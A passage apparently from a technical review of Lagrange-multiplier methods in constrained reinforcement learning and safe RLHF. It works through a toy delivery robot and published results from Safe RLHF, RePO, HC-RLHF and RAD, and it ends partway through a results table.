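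A slightly different mistake is to minimise the policy's loss over the multiplier $\lambda$ as well, which always sends $\lambda$ towards zero. *SGPC* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the policy and the multiplier have separate losses. The policy's loss is $\lambda$ times the cost, minus the reward. Leaving the limit out of this loss makes no difference to the policy. But the slope of the loss with respect to $\lambda$ is the cost, which is never negative for the robot, so minimising over $\lambda$ would lower it whenever the robot took any shortcuts, even within its limit. The learned weights in Kendall and colleagues' plain weighted sum of losses go to zero for the same reason.

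### What happens while the reward is growing

The required $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $\rho$, and for the robot it is $4\rho$. Stooke and colleagues add that the multiplier's starting value and step size must grow by the same factor if training is to unfold in the same way. Dividing the update by a constant $\rho$ shows why:

$$\frac{\lambda_{k+1}}{\rho} = \max\left(\frac{\lambda_k}{\rho} + \frac{\eta}{\rho}\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d),\; 0\right)$$

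The best policy depends only on the relative weight $\lambda/\rho$, so a tenfold larger reward has the same effect as a tenfold smaller step size. If $\rho$ is 10 from the start, $\lambda$ still reaches its target, but it needs 445 updates instead of 45.

If $\rho$ keeps growing, the target keeps moving. Suppose the required $\lambda$ rises by $v$ per update. To stay level with it, $\lambda$ must also rise by $v$ per update on average, and the update rule raises it by $\eta$ times the excess cost. The average excess $e$ therefore settles where

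$$\eta\, e = v \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e = \frac{v}{\eta}$$

A multiplier can follow a growing reward only if the system keeps exceeding its limit, since nothing else makes $\lambda$ rise.

Suppose $\rho$ grows steadily from 1 to 10 over 1,000 updates, and $\lambda$ starts at the correct value of 4. The required value rises to 40, so $v = 36/1{,}000 = 0.036$. The figures in the table follow from the update rule and the robot's rewards, not from an experiment.

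| Step size | Average excess needed | Trips using the shortcut while ρ grows | λ when ρ reaches 10 (40 needed) | Further updates to catch up | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 14% | about 40 | 0 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 46% | about 40 | 0 | 360 |
| 0.04 | 0.9 | 100% | 40 | 0 | 900 |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | 100% | 31 | 333 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 100% | 13 | 3,000 | 3,600 |

With a step size of 0.1, the robot takes the shortcut on 46% of trips instead of 10%. With a step size of 0.03, $\lambda$ could keep up with $\rho$ only if the excess averaged 1.2. The excess is at most 0.9, when the robot takes the shortcut on every trip, so $\lambda$ falls behind. The robot then takes the shortcut on every trip until $\rho$ has stopped growing and $\lambda$ has caught up.

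The last column adds up the excess over all updates. If each update covers 100 trips, a total of 360 means 36,000 more shortcuts than the limit allows. This total does not depend on how quickly $\rho$ grows. As long as $\lambda$ never hits zero, it equals the sum of its past changes, so

$$\sum_k \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big) = \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta}$$

If the growth took 10,000 updates instead of 1,000, a step size of 0.1 would leave an average excess of only 0.036. The slower growth would make the violation harder to notice in any one update, but the robot would still take 36,000 extra shortcuts in total.

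A refit usually changes the scale in one jump. If a new reward model doubles $\rho$ from 1 to 2, $\lambda$ has to rise from 4 to 8, and with a step size of 0.1 the robot takes every shortcut for about 45 updates. If a team refits often and trains only briefly between refits, $\lambda$ might never rise enough to stop the shortcuts. A designer who knows how much the scale changed could avoid this by multiplying $\lambda$ by the same factor at each refit.

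The multiplier still has an advantage over a frozen coefficient. Once $\rho$ stops growing, $\lambda$ catches up and the average cost returns to its limit, whereas a fixed penalty of 5 stays too small. Engineers can also use $\lambda$ as an early warning, which a fixed penalty doesn't provide. If it climbs from 4 to 12, they know that the pressure to take the shortcut has tripled.

### Caps and slow recovery

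Engineers often cap $\lambda$ because a very large multiplier can make training unstable. With a cap of 20, the robot stays within its limit only until $\rho$ reaches 5. Beyond that, the required multiplier is above 20, so $\lambda$ acts as a fixed penalty of 20 and the robot takes the shortcut on every trip. A multiplier stuck at its maximum is easy to spot in a training log.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) had already used a cap of this kind in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, where they trained robots to use as little effort as possible while reaching a required level of task success. The multiplier applied to task success and could grow very large early in training, before the robot had learned the task. They rescaled the objective so that the weights on success and effort summed to one, and capped the multiplier so that effort always kept at least a small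 share. If that share were 1%, the cap would be 99. The right cap depends on the problem, and a cap of 20 would have been far too low for the longest runs in Chen and colleagues' heating study.

A multiplier that has risen too far can take a long time to come down. The robot's excess can be as large as 0.9, but its slack is never more than 0.1, so $\lambda$ can rise nine times as fast as it can fall. Suppose a refit shrinks $\rho$ from 10 back to 1. With a step size of 0.1, $\lambda$ needs 3,600 updates to fall from 40 to 4, and the robot takes no shortcuts during that time. Rising from 4 to 40 takes only 400 updates. Keeping $\lambda$ too high errs on the side of safety, but engineers who see poor rewards for thousands of updates may be tempted to reset it by hand.

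Stricter limits make recovery even slower. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, consider a system that must be safe with 99.9% probability. Even a perfectly safe policy exceeds this requirement by only 0.001, so the sum of past violations that determines the multiplier can fall by no more than 0.001 per update. They stop adding to the sum while the violation is large, which prevents $\lambda$ from overshooting early in training.

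That solution could backfire if the reward is growing. Suppose the robot's multiplier stopped accumulating whenever the excess was above 0.5. If $\lambda$ grew too slowly to keep up with the reward and the robot began taking every shortcut, the excess would be 0.9, so the accumulated part of $\lambda$ would stop rising when a larger penalty was most needed. The rule works the same way whether the policy is unsafe because it is untrained or because the reward has outgrown the penalty.

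### Rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10

Stooke and colleagues tested the effect of reward scale in PointGoal1, a Safety Gym task in which a simple simulated robot moves towards a series of goals, often with hazards in its path. They trained the robot with a cost limit of 25 per episode and its rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, and kept the Lagrange multiplier's settings the same.

Training differed greatly across the three cases. Making the rewards ten times as large had the same effect as dividing the multiplier's settings by ten. The three multipliers differed by factors of roughly ten, as the theory predicts, except that the largest had not reached its full value by the end of the run. In further tests, training behaved the same when the step size grew in proportion to the reward, with step sizes of 0.1 for $\rho = 10$, 0.01 for $\rho = 1$ and 0.001 for $\rho = 0.1$.

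They then removed the dependence on scale by comparing gradients, which measure how strongly the reward and the cost each push on the policy's parameters. At each update they multiplied the cost gradient by

$$\beta = \frac{\lVert\nabla J_r\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_c\rVert}$$

With this *gradient balancing*, the reward and cost gradients are equally large when $\lambda = 1$. Training was nearly identical across the hundredfold range of reward scales. Results were similar in a harder task with a four-legged robot. An alternative that measured how far each gradient would change the policy's behaviour also worked, but less consistently.

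In the delivery example, the reward gradient is $4\rho$ times the cost gradient, so $\beta = 4\rho$ and the required multiplier is 1 at every $\rho$. $\beta$ rises with $\rho$ even if there are no violations. Stooke and colleagues smoothed $\beta$ over roughly the last ten updates, so it would lag slightly behind a growing reward, but much less than a multiplier that has to climb from 4 to 40.

Balancing would also protect a constant coefficient. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1.25, the robot's effective penalty is $5\rho$, which always exceeds the shortcut's advantage of $4\rho$. The protection from scale therefore comes from the balancing, while adjusting the multiplier serves to find the right relative weight. However, balancing treats a real increase in the shortcut's value the same as a change of units. If a shortcut started saving lives and its advantage rose a hundredfold, the balanced penalty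 would rise a hundredfold too. The designer wants this for a strict limit on harm, but may not want it for a preference.

The experiment confirms that a larger reward slows the multiplier's progress, but each run used a fixed reward scale, so it does not measure the excess cost while a reward is growing. In the nearest test, Stooke and colleagues changed the cost limit instead of the reward. They raised the limit from 10 to 35 five million steps into training on PointGoal1 to see whether the cost would overshoot the new limit.

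### Responding faster

That test was part of their main proposal, which borrows from the controllers that engineers use to regulate machines. The ordinary multiplier is an *integral* controller, because it responds to the sum of past violations. Such controllers tend to overshoot and oscillate. By the time the cost has fallen to its limit, the sum is still high, so the penalty stays too large for a while. Stooke and colleagues added two terms:

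$$\lambda_k = \Big(K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I \sum_{j\le k}\Delta_j + K_D\,(J_{c,k} - J_{c,k-1})_+\Big)_+$$

$\Delta_k$ is the current excess, and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The rule also stops the running sum from going below zero. The *proportional* term, with coefficient $K_P$, responds to the present violation. The *derivative* term, with coefficient $K_D$, responds when the cost is rising, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are both zero, the rule reduces to the ordinary multiplier with step size $K_I$.

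The proportional term removed most of the oscillation in their experiments and reduced the total violation during training for step sizes below 0.1. In tests with a four-legged robot, it also achieved combinations of high reward and low violation that the ordinary multiplier did not reach at any step size. The derivative term prevented overshoot and made the cost rise more gradually after the limit changed on PointGoal1.

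However, neither the proportional term nor the derivative term removes the lag behind a steadily growing reward. If the excess is constant, the first is constant and the second is zero. Only the summed excess can keep raising $\lambda$, so the average excess still settles at $v/K_I$. A large proportional term can delay this because it supplies much of the required penalty at first.

A larger step size reduces the lag but can make the penalty unstable. In one of the harder tasks, the ordinary multiplier with a step size of 0.1 controlled violations quickly, but the penalty swung between extremes and the robot got lower rewards. With a step size of 0.001 and a proportional term, the penalty stayed fairly steady and rewards remained high. Designers who expect the reward to grow therefore have a reason to prefer gradient balancing to a very large step size.

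Peng and colleagues use the same comparison to explain penalties without memory, treating a quadratic penalty on violations as a purely proportional controller. For the delivery robot, a penalty of $\tfrac12 K_P(p-0.1)^2$ on frequencies above 10% stops shortcuts from increasing once $K_P(p - 0.1) = 4\rho$. With $K_P = 40$, the excess over 10% is 0.1 at $\rho = 1$, 0.2 at $\rho = 2$ and 0.9 at $\rho = 9$. Unlike the fixed penalties in earlier sections, this penalty fails gradually, but it never brings the excess back to zero.

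### What the theory guarantees

Lagrange multiplier methods rely on *duality*. For each $\lambda \ge 0$, let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $J_r - \lambda(J_c-d)$ that any policy can reach. This is never lower than the best reward within the limit, because a policy within the limit has $J_c \le d$, so the penalty term can't lower its score below $J_r$. The lowest value of $D(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on the best reward within the limit, and the difference between the two is the *duality gap*. If the gap were large, training could miss that reward even with the best multiplier.

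For the robot,

$$D(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 10\rho - 0.9\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \le 4\rho\\ 6\rho + 0.1\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \ge 4\rho\end{cases}$$

$D$ is lowest at $\lambda = 4\rho$, where it equals $6.4\rho$. Taking the shortcut on exactly 10% of trips also earns $6.4\rho$, so the gap is zero at every scale.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this holds in general, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets every requirement by some margin. The proof uses the fact that, for any two policies, there is a third whose long-run frequencies of states and actions are a weighted average of theirs, so its reward and cost are averages of theirs with the same weights. This rules out the kind of gap that appears in Ramirez and colleagues' cosine example when the system cannot choose at random.

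The result weakens when a neural network represents the policy, because it can do so only approximately. Paternain and colleagues prove that the loss is proportional to the approximation error, but they concede that many networks used in practice are too restricted for this guarantee because they output only an average action and sometimes a spread. The result also weakens when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a system must meet its limit under the worst of a range of transition probabilities. The duality gap is positive in this example and falls to zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

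Paternain and colleagues also bound the number of multiplier updates needed to come within a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, apart from some fixed error terms:

$$K \le \frac{(\lambda_0 - \lambda^*)^2}{2\eta\varepsilon}$$

If training starts from $\lambda_0 = 0$, multiplying the reward by 10 multiplies $\lambda^*$ by 10 and the bound by 100. If the designer accepts a tenfold larger error because rewards are ten times as large, the bound grows only tenfold. Either way, a fixed step size gives a weaker guarantee when the reward is larger.

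The theorem also assumes that training nearly finishes optimising the policy before each multiplier update. They illustrated the effect of relaxing this assumption with a simulated agent that had to cross a river by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when they computed the best policy exactly for each $\lambda$. With only one training step between multiplier updates, the gap shrank more slowly and ended near zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases.

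### When the right multiplier doesn't give the right policy

A zero gap means that the best multiplier gives the right value for the optimum, but training with that multiplier may still produce the wrong policy. At $\lambda = 4\rho$, the robot gets the same score whether it takes the shortcut on none of its trips, 10% or all of them. With a slightly smaller multiplier it always takes the shortcut, and with a slightly larger one it never does.

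*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which this matters even more. A robot moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. It can achieve this by choosing at random between its two options in every location, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each.

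Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for time at the base, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for time at the first and second sites. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the sites. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$, the robot stays at the first site forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same. No weighted sum of these rewards with fixed coefficients singles out the required behaviour.

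The changing multiplier meets the requirement by making the robot switch between policies. When the robot has visited a site too rarely, that site's multiplier grows until the robot goes there. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if the updates continue forever, the long-run averages satisfy the requirements with probability one, and the average reward falls short of the optimum by at most $\eta B^2/2$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ is the largest possible deviation from a requirement in one step. For the delivery robot, $B$ is 0.9, so the shortfall is at most about 0.04 with a step size of 0.1 and about 0.4 with a step size of 1. A larger step size reduces the lag behind a growing reward but allows a larger shortfall.

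The guarantee covers the whole sequence of policies, not the last one. Engineers usually stop training and deploy the final policy, and for the delivery robot that policy takes either every shortcut or none. They would not see this in a training log that showed an average of exactly 10%. A KL term or a policy that changes gradually can smooth out the switch between the two extremes, but the deployed policy still needs its own test.

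Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' solution, *state augmentation*, makes $\lambda$ an extra input to the policy. During training, the policy learns the best behaviour for many values of $\lambda$. During operation, a simple program keeps updating $\lambda$ from the measured results, and the policy switches behaviour immediately. With ordinary training, the policy has to relearn its behaviour whenever $\lambda$ crosses a threshold. In their example, a multiplier crossed its threshold after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. The lag calculation above assumes that the policy responds at once, so a real system could exceed its limit by more.

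A policy can also track its constraint directly. In an earlier method discussed in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), the state includes a running safety budget, and the reward becomes minus infinity once the budget is exceeded. No finite growth in the reward can outweigh that penalty. The paper instead uses a bounded penalty, which allows it to prove limits on both lost reward and violations. But a penalty of constant size would again lose its effect if the reward grew enough.

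### Multipliers in recent experiments

The multiplier's settings are still hard to choose in practice. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the guide to a software library for safe reinforcement learning, notes that a large starting value or step size may lead to low rewards and a small one to violations. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a poor step size is usually less harmful than a poor penalty coefficient, because the coefficient changes which problem training solves, while the step size changes only how training solves it. In one of their examples, a classifier had to assign at least 70% of its predictions to one class, and a much wider range of step sizes than of fixed coefficients gave satisfactory results. Their distinction holds less well when the reward grows, because the step size then determines how far the system exceeds its limit.

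The largest recent comparison is *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues ran 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. In four tasks a robot moved around hazards, and in the other four a walking or running robot had to respect a speed limit. For each task, the team trained policies with 25 constant multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They then compared the best constant for a given cost limit with the ordinary multiplier update and with a version that added a proportional term. Each task had two cost limits, giving 16 comparisons, and each result is an average over ten runs.

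| Method | Average cost above the limit | Largest relative overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant multiplier | 7 of 16 | 506 against a limit of 400 |
| Ordinary update | 4 of 16 | 27.8 against a limit of 25 |
| Update with proportional term | 7 of 16 | 27.5 against a limit of 10 |

The ordinary update met the limit most often, and missed it by at most 11%. But among the methods that met the limit, the one with the highest reward varied from task to task, and even between two limits for the same task. Results also varied so much between runs that a method could meet the limit on average and still violate it in a particular run. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should therefore train with a stricter limit than the one they need to meet.

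The proportional version may have performed poorly because of its settings. Spoor and colleagues tested only one combination, in which the coefficient on the sum of past violations was 0.0001, while the ordinary update used a step size of 0.035. If $\lambda$ changed once per batch of 20,000 steps, a run had 1,750 updates, and a constant excess of 10 would have raised the accumulated part of the multiplier by only 1.75 over the run. With the same excess, the ordinary rule would have raised the multiplier by 0.35 in a single update.

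All of these runs, including those with a constant multiplier, used Stooke and colleagues' gradient balancing. Balancing removes most of the effect of reward scale, so the comparison shows how well the methods find the right relative weight. Even with balancing, the best constant differed greatly between tasks, so a multiplier of 1 was not right for all of them. A frozen coefficient without balancing would be affected by both the differences between tasks and the scale of the reward.

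Researchers are still trying to make the updates more stable. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute frequent violations to delay in both the ordinary multiplier and the version with proportional and derivative terms. They replace both with a controller designed to estimate and compensate for disturbances, and report up to 74% fewer safety violations and up to 67% lower average costs.

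*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) also reports that multipliers often oscillate, in this case in methods that learn from stored experience. It uses an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a quadratic penalty to the multiplier term, and the resulting policies met the safety limits in every task tested. Ramirez and colleagues used an augmented Lagrangian to solve their cosine example at every cost limit they tried. If the reward grew, a quadratic penalty with a constant coefficient would gradually lose its stabilising effect, and the multiplier would have to supply a growing share of the total penalty.

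## What happened when language models were trained with a separate harm model?

Most of the evidence on Lagrange multipliers comes from simulated robots, whose designers can write the cost function by hand. For a language model, the cost, like the reward, has to come from human judgements. Dai and colleagues describe Safe RLHF as the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. Safe RLHF uses a multiplier to balance its reward model against its cost model.

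### Separate labels

Annotators agreed with one another more often when they ranked responses separately for helpfulness (69.0% agreement) and safety (66.5%) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the single preferences, it became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists several earlier papers containing warnings against using one preference model for both qualities, including *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by Moskovitz and colleagues.

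More consistent labels also tend to produce larger reward scores. If every pair of responses is equally hard to judge, 61.7% agreement means that each annotator picks the more popular response 74% of the time, which gives a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.05. At 69.0% agreement, each annotator picks it 81% of the time, and the gap is 1.44, which is 36% larger. That exceeds the 25% growth needed to overcome the delivery robot's penalty.

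The cost model's zero point is an imaginary response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Labelling a response unsafe then amounts to judging it more harmful than the border response, so the Bradley–Terry formula applies. A response with a cost of 2 has an 88% chance of being labelled unsafe, and one with a cost of −3 has a 5% chance. Dai and colleagues also tried using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, without any harm rankings, but this was much less effective at making the language model harmless.

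### How the multiplier moved

Safe RLHF does not use the ordinary multiplier update. It updates the logarithm of $\lambda$:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)$$

$\alpha$ is the step size, $d$ is the cost limit, and $J_c$ is the average cost, which training estimates with a moving average. Each update multiplies $\lambda$ by a factor instead of adding to it, so $\lambda$ never reaches zero. The factor gets larger as $\lambda$ grows, which helps when rewards are large. Suppose the delivery robot may take the shortcut on 10% of trips, and $\lambda$ starts at 1 with $\alpha = 0.01$. At $\rho = 1$, $\lambda$ passes the required value of 4 after about 84 updates. At $\rho = 10$, it passes the required value of 40 after about 111. The ordinary rule in the previous section took 45 and 445 updates.

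The drawback is that a small $\lambda$ responds slowly. With $\alpha = 0.04$, if the average cost stays 10 below the limit for 100 updates, $\lambda$ falls from 1 to about 0.02. If the average cost then rises to 2 above the limit, $\lambda$ takes about 500 updates to return to 1.

Safe RLHF also divides the reward and the penalty by $1+\lambda$, but leaves the KL term outside the division:

$$\frac{R-\lambda C}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

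This stops a growing reward from overwhelming the KL term, provided $\lambda$ grows with it. For the robot, $\lambda$ has to be about $4\rho$, so the shortcut's advantage in reward is $4\rho/(1+4\rho)$ after the division. That is 0.80 at $\rho = 1$ and 0.98 at $\rho = 10$. But if $\lambda$ is still 4 when $\rho$ reaches 10, the advantage is 8, and the KL term does little to discourage the shortcut until $\lambda$ catches up.

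Dai and colleagues changed several of the settings between rounds:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value of λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Penalty on squared reward and cost scores | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row matters for the scale factor because a penalty on squared scores keeps them small. The reward models of rounds two and three therefore probably had a different scale from the first. Each round started with a new $\lambda$ chosen by hand, so the multiplier never had to adjust to that change during training.

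### Seven fixed weights

To test whether the changing multiplier helped, Dai and colleagues also trained models with a fixed penalty, using weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 5 and above improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 and below did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

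This is good evidence that a multiplier can beat a coarse search over fixed weights, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight would have done as well, because the search included no weights between 2 and 5.

The same runs also indicate roughly what would happen if the reward grew. Apart from the KL term, a weight of 5 with rewards ten times as large gives the same trade-off as a weight of 0.5. So if rewards grew tenfold at a weight of 5, the model would lose too much safety instead of too much helpfulness.

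### From 53% to 2.45%

Safe RLHF is best known for reducing harmful responses over three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the model after the third round. The final model's Elo rating, a score computed from human judges' pairwise comparisons, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness.

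The fall cannot be credited to the multiplier alone, because each round also had a new reward model, a new cost model and a new mix of prompts. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training set. The cost limit also became stricter after the first round. The fall shows that the whole procedure worked, but not how much any one part contributed, or what would have happened if the cost model had stayed frozen while the rest was updated.

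The cost models also made mistakes. The first correctly classified 95.6% of its test responses as safe or unsafe, but the second and third correctly classified only 84.5% and 85.9% of theirs. The multiplier enforces a limit on the cost model's scores, so it cannot correct harm that the cost model misses.

### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

Even when every score is correct, a limit on average cost can allow unsafe answers. Suppose a model gives two answers, with costs of −3 and +2. The average is −0.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this *safety compensation*.

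The delivery robot didn't have this problem when its costs were 0 and 1, because safe trips couldn't offset the cost of shortcuts. Suppose a cost model gives the safe route −3 and the shortcut +2, with a limit of 0. If the robot takes the shortcut on a fraction $p$ of trips, its average cost is $-3+5p$, so it can take the shortcut on 60% of trips. It will do so at every $\rho$, even with a perfect multiplier. If the cost model later gives the safe route −8, the permitted share rises to 80%, although the shortcut is as dangerous as before.

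To test whether this happens in practice, Peng and colleagues chose a set of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average harm score was already below the limit but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with Safe RLHF on those prompts brought little further improvement. In related runs, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with Peng and colleagues' method.

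Their method, *Rectified Policy Optimization* (RePO), replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(c(x,y),\,0)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

A very safe answer now counts the same as one that is just safe enough, so it cannot offset an unsafe answer. In the two-answer example, the average becomes $(0+2)/2 = 1$, which violates a limit of 0.

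The coefficient $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the average violation and never falls, because violations are never negative. It is therefore not a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense. The duality results in the previous section also require a policy whose average violation is strictly below the limit, which is impossible here because the limit is zero.

The robot's rectified cost is $2p$, so it should never take the shortcut. Never taking it requires $2\lambda > 4\rho$, or $\lambda > 2\rho$. At $\rho = 1$, starting from $\lambda = 1$ with a step size of 0.1, $\lambda$ rises by 0.2 per update and passes 2 on the sixth.

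But RePO also caps $\lambda$, and the cap was 15 in the experiments with Alpaca-7B. With that cap, the robot would return to the shortcut once $\rho$ exceeded 7.5. Once $\lambda$ reaches the cap, RePO uses a rectified penalty with a fixed weight, similar to the one Certifiable Safe RLHF uses from the start.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO on two starting models. The second and third columns of results come from the same cost model that RePO used in training. GPT-4 judged responses to a different set of prompts, most of them designed to test safety.

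| Starting model | Method | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
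| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Alpaca-7B rows show that average cost is a poor guide to how many responses are unsafe. The Safe RLHF model, the released first-round version, was trained with a cost limit of 0. Its average cost on the test prompts was 12.5 below that limit, yet 9.4% of its responses were unsafe. RePO's average cost was only slightly lower, but its share of unsafe responses was less than half as large.

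Rectification may not explain the whole improvement. RePO multiplies the reward's training signal by a hand-chosen factor, 0.1 for Alpaca-7B and 0.05 for Llama 3.2-3B. The settings for the Safe RLHF run on Llama 3.2-3B list no such factor. If that run used the reward at full size, the same $\lambda$ had twenty times as much relative weight in RePO. RePO's policy also had a learning rate 2.5 times as high. A comparison with equal reward scales would separate the effect of rectification from that of a smaller reward.

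### Testing the finished model

Neither method checks the final model before releasing it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a check. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains with a deliberately pessimistic constraint. It adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs to their average, and requires the sum to stay within the limit. It then runs the trained model on prompts that it had set aside and computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

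$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $\bar c$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the cost over $m$ test responses, and $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is above the limit, the method returns no model. If the distribution of prompts stays the same and the sample average is normally distributed, the chance of returning a model that exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$.

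Suppose the delivery robot's limit is 10% and $\delta$ is 0.1. If the robot takes the shortcut on 80 of 1,000 test trips, the upper bound is 9.1% and it passes. If it takes the shortcut on 8 of 100 trips, the bound is 11.5% and it fails, even though the frequency is 8% in both cases.

The test does not use the reward, so growth in $\rho$ cannot affect it. If a refit doubled the reward and the multiplier did not grow enough to match, the robot would take every shortcut and fail the test. The designer would then have no new model, but would not release an unsafe one by mistake. This protection applies only if the designer repeats the test after every refit, ideally with new prompts.

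In 30 trials with a small language model and $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the harm limit. A method with a true failure rate of 10% would have no failures in 30 trials only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every trained model passed the safety test, so the trials show that the pessimistic training worked but provide little evidence of how well the test catches models that exceed the limit.

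Chittepu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2-3B with five cost limits. HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. They ran each case only once. On responses to 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, with ties in the rest.

The guarantee covers average cost, so safe answers can compensate for unsafe ones. Chittepu and colleagues also left out the part of Safe RLHF's loss that fixes the cost model's zero point, and trained the cost model only on comparisons. The test reliably shows whether the average cost is below the limit of zero, but nothing in the training ensures that zero separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

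### Constraining the whole range of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, try to replace the average with a comparison of all the costs. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), sorts the costs of the trained model's answers from lowest to highest, does the same for the starting model, and compares the two lists position by position. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost at position $q$ in the trained model's list, where $q$ runs from 0 for the safest answer to 1 for the most harmful. The constraint is

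$$\int_0^1 \omega(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The function $\omega$ sets how much each position counts, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. Comparing two models also makes the arbitrary zero point irrelevant, because a constant added to every cost cancels out.

The aim is *first-order stochastic dominance*, meaning that the trained model is at least as safe at every position. The constraint doesn't guarantee this, because it includes only improvements, not positions where the model has become worse. With equal weights, it is weaker than a limit on average cost. The fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations, so a model whose average cost falls by $\kappa$ must have improvements of at least $\kappa$, but improvements of $\kappa$ don't guarantee that fall.

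Suppose half of the starting model's answers have a cost of −2, the other half have a cost of +2, and $\kappa$ is 10. If training changes these costs to −24 and +10, the first half improves by 22, which averages to 11 over all answers and meets the constraint. But the unsafe answers have become much worse, and the average cost of −7 would fail the equivalent limit of −10. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the deteriorations vanish, and report that these typically approach zero near the end of training.

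Unequal weights can make the constraint much more useful. If $\omega$ is zero except for the most harmful answers, making safe answers safer doesn't help satisfy the constraint. One version of RAD does this with a weighting called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which averages the costs of the worst answers. Another gives all positions some weight, with the weight increasing exponentially towards the harmful end.

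The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with each version and with Safe RLHF, using three random seeds. They measured the share of safe responses with their cost model, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests that they had not used in training.

| Method | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
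| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
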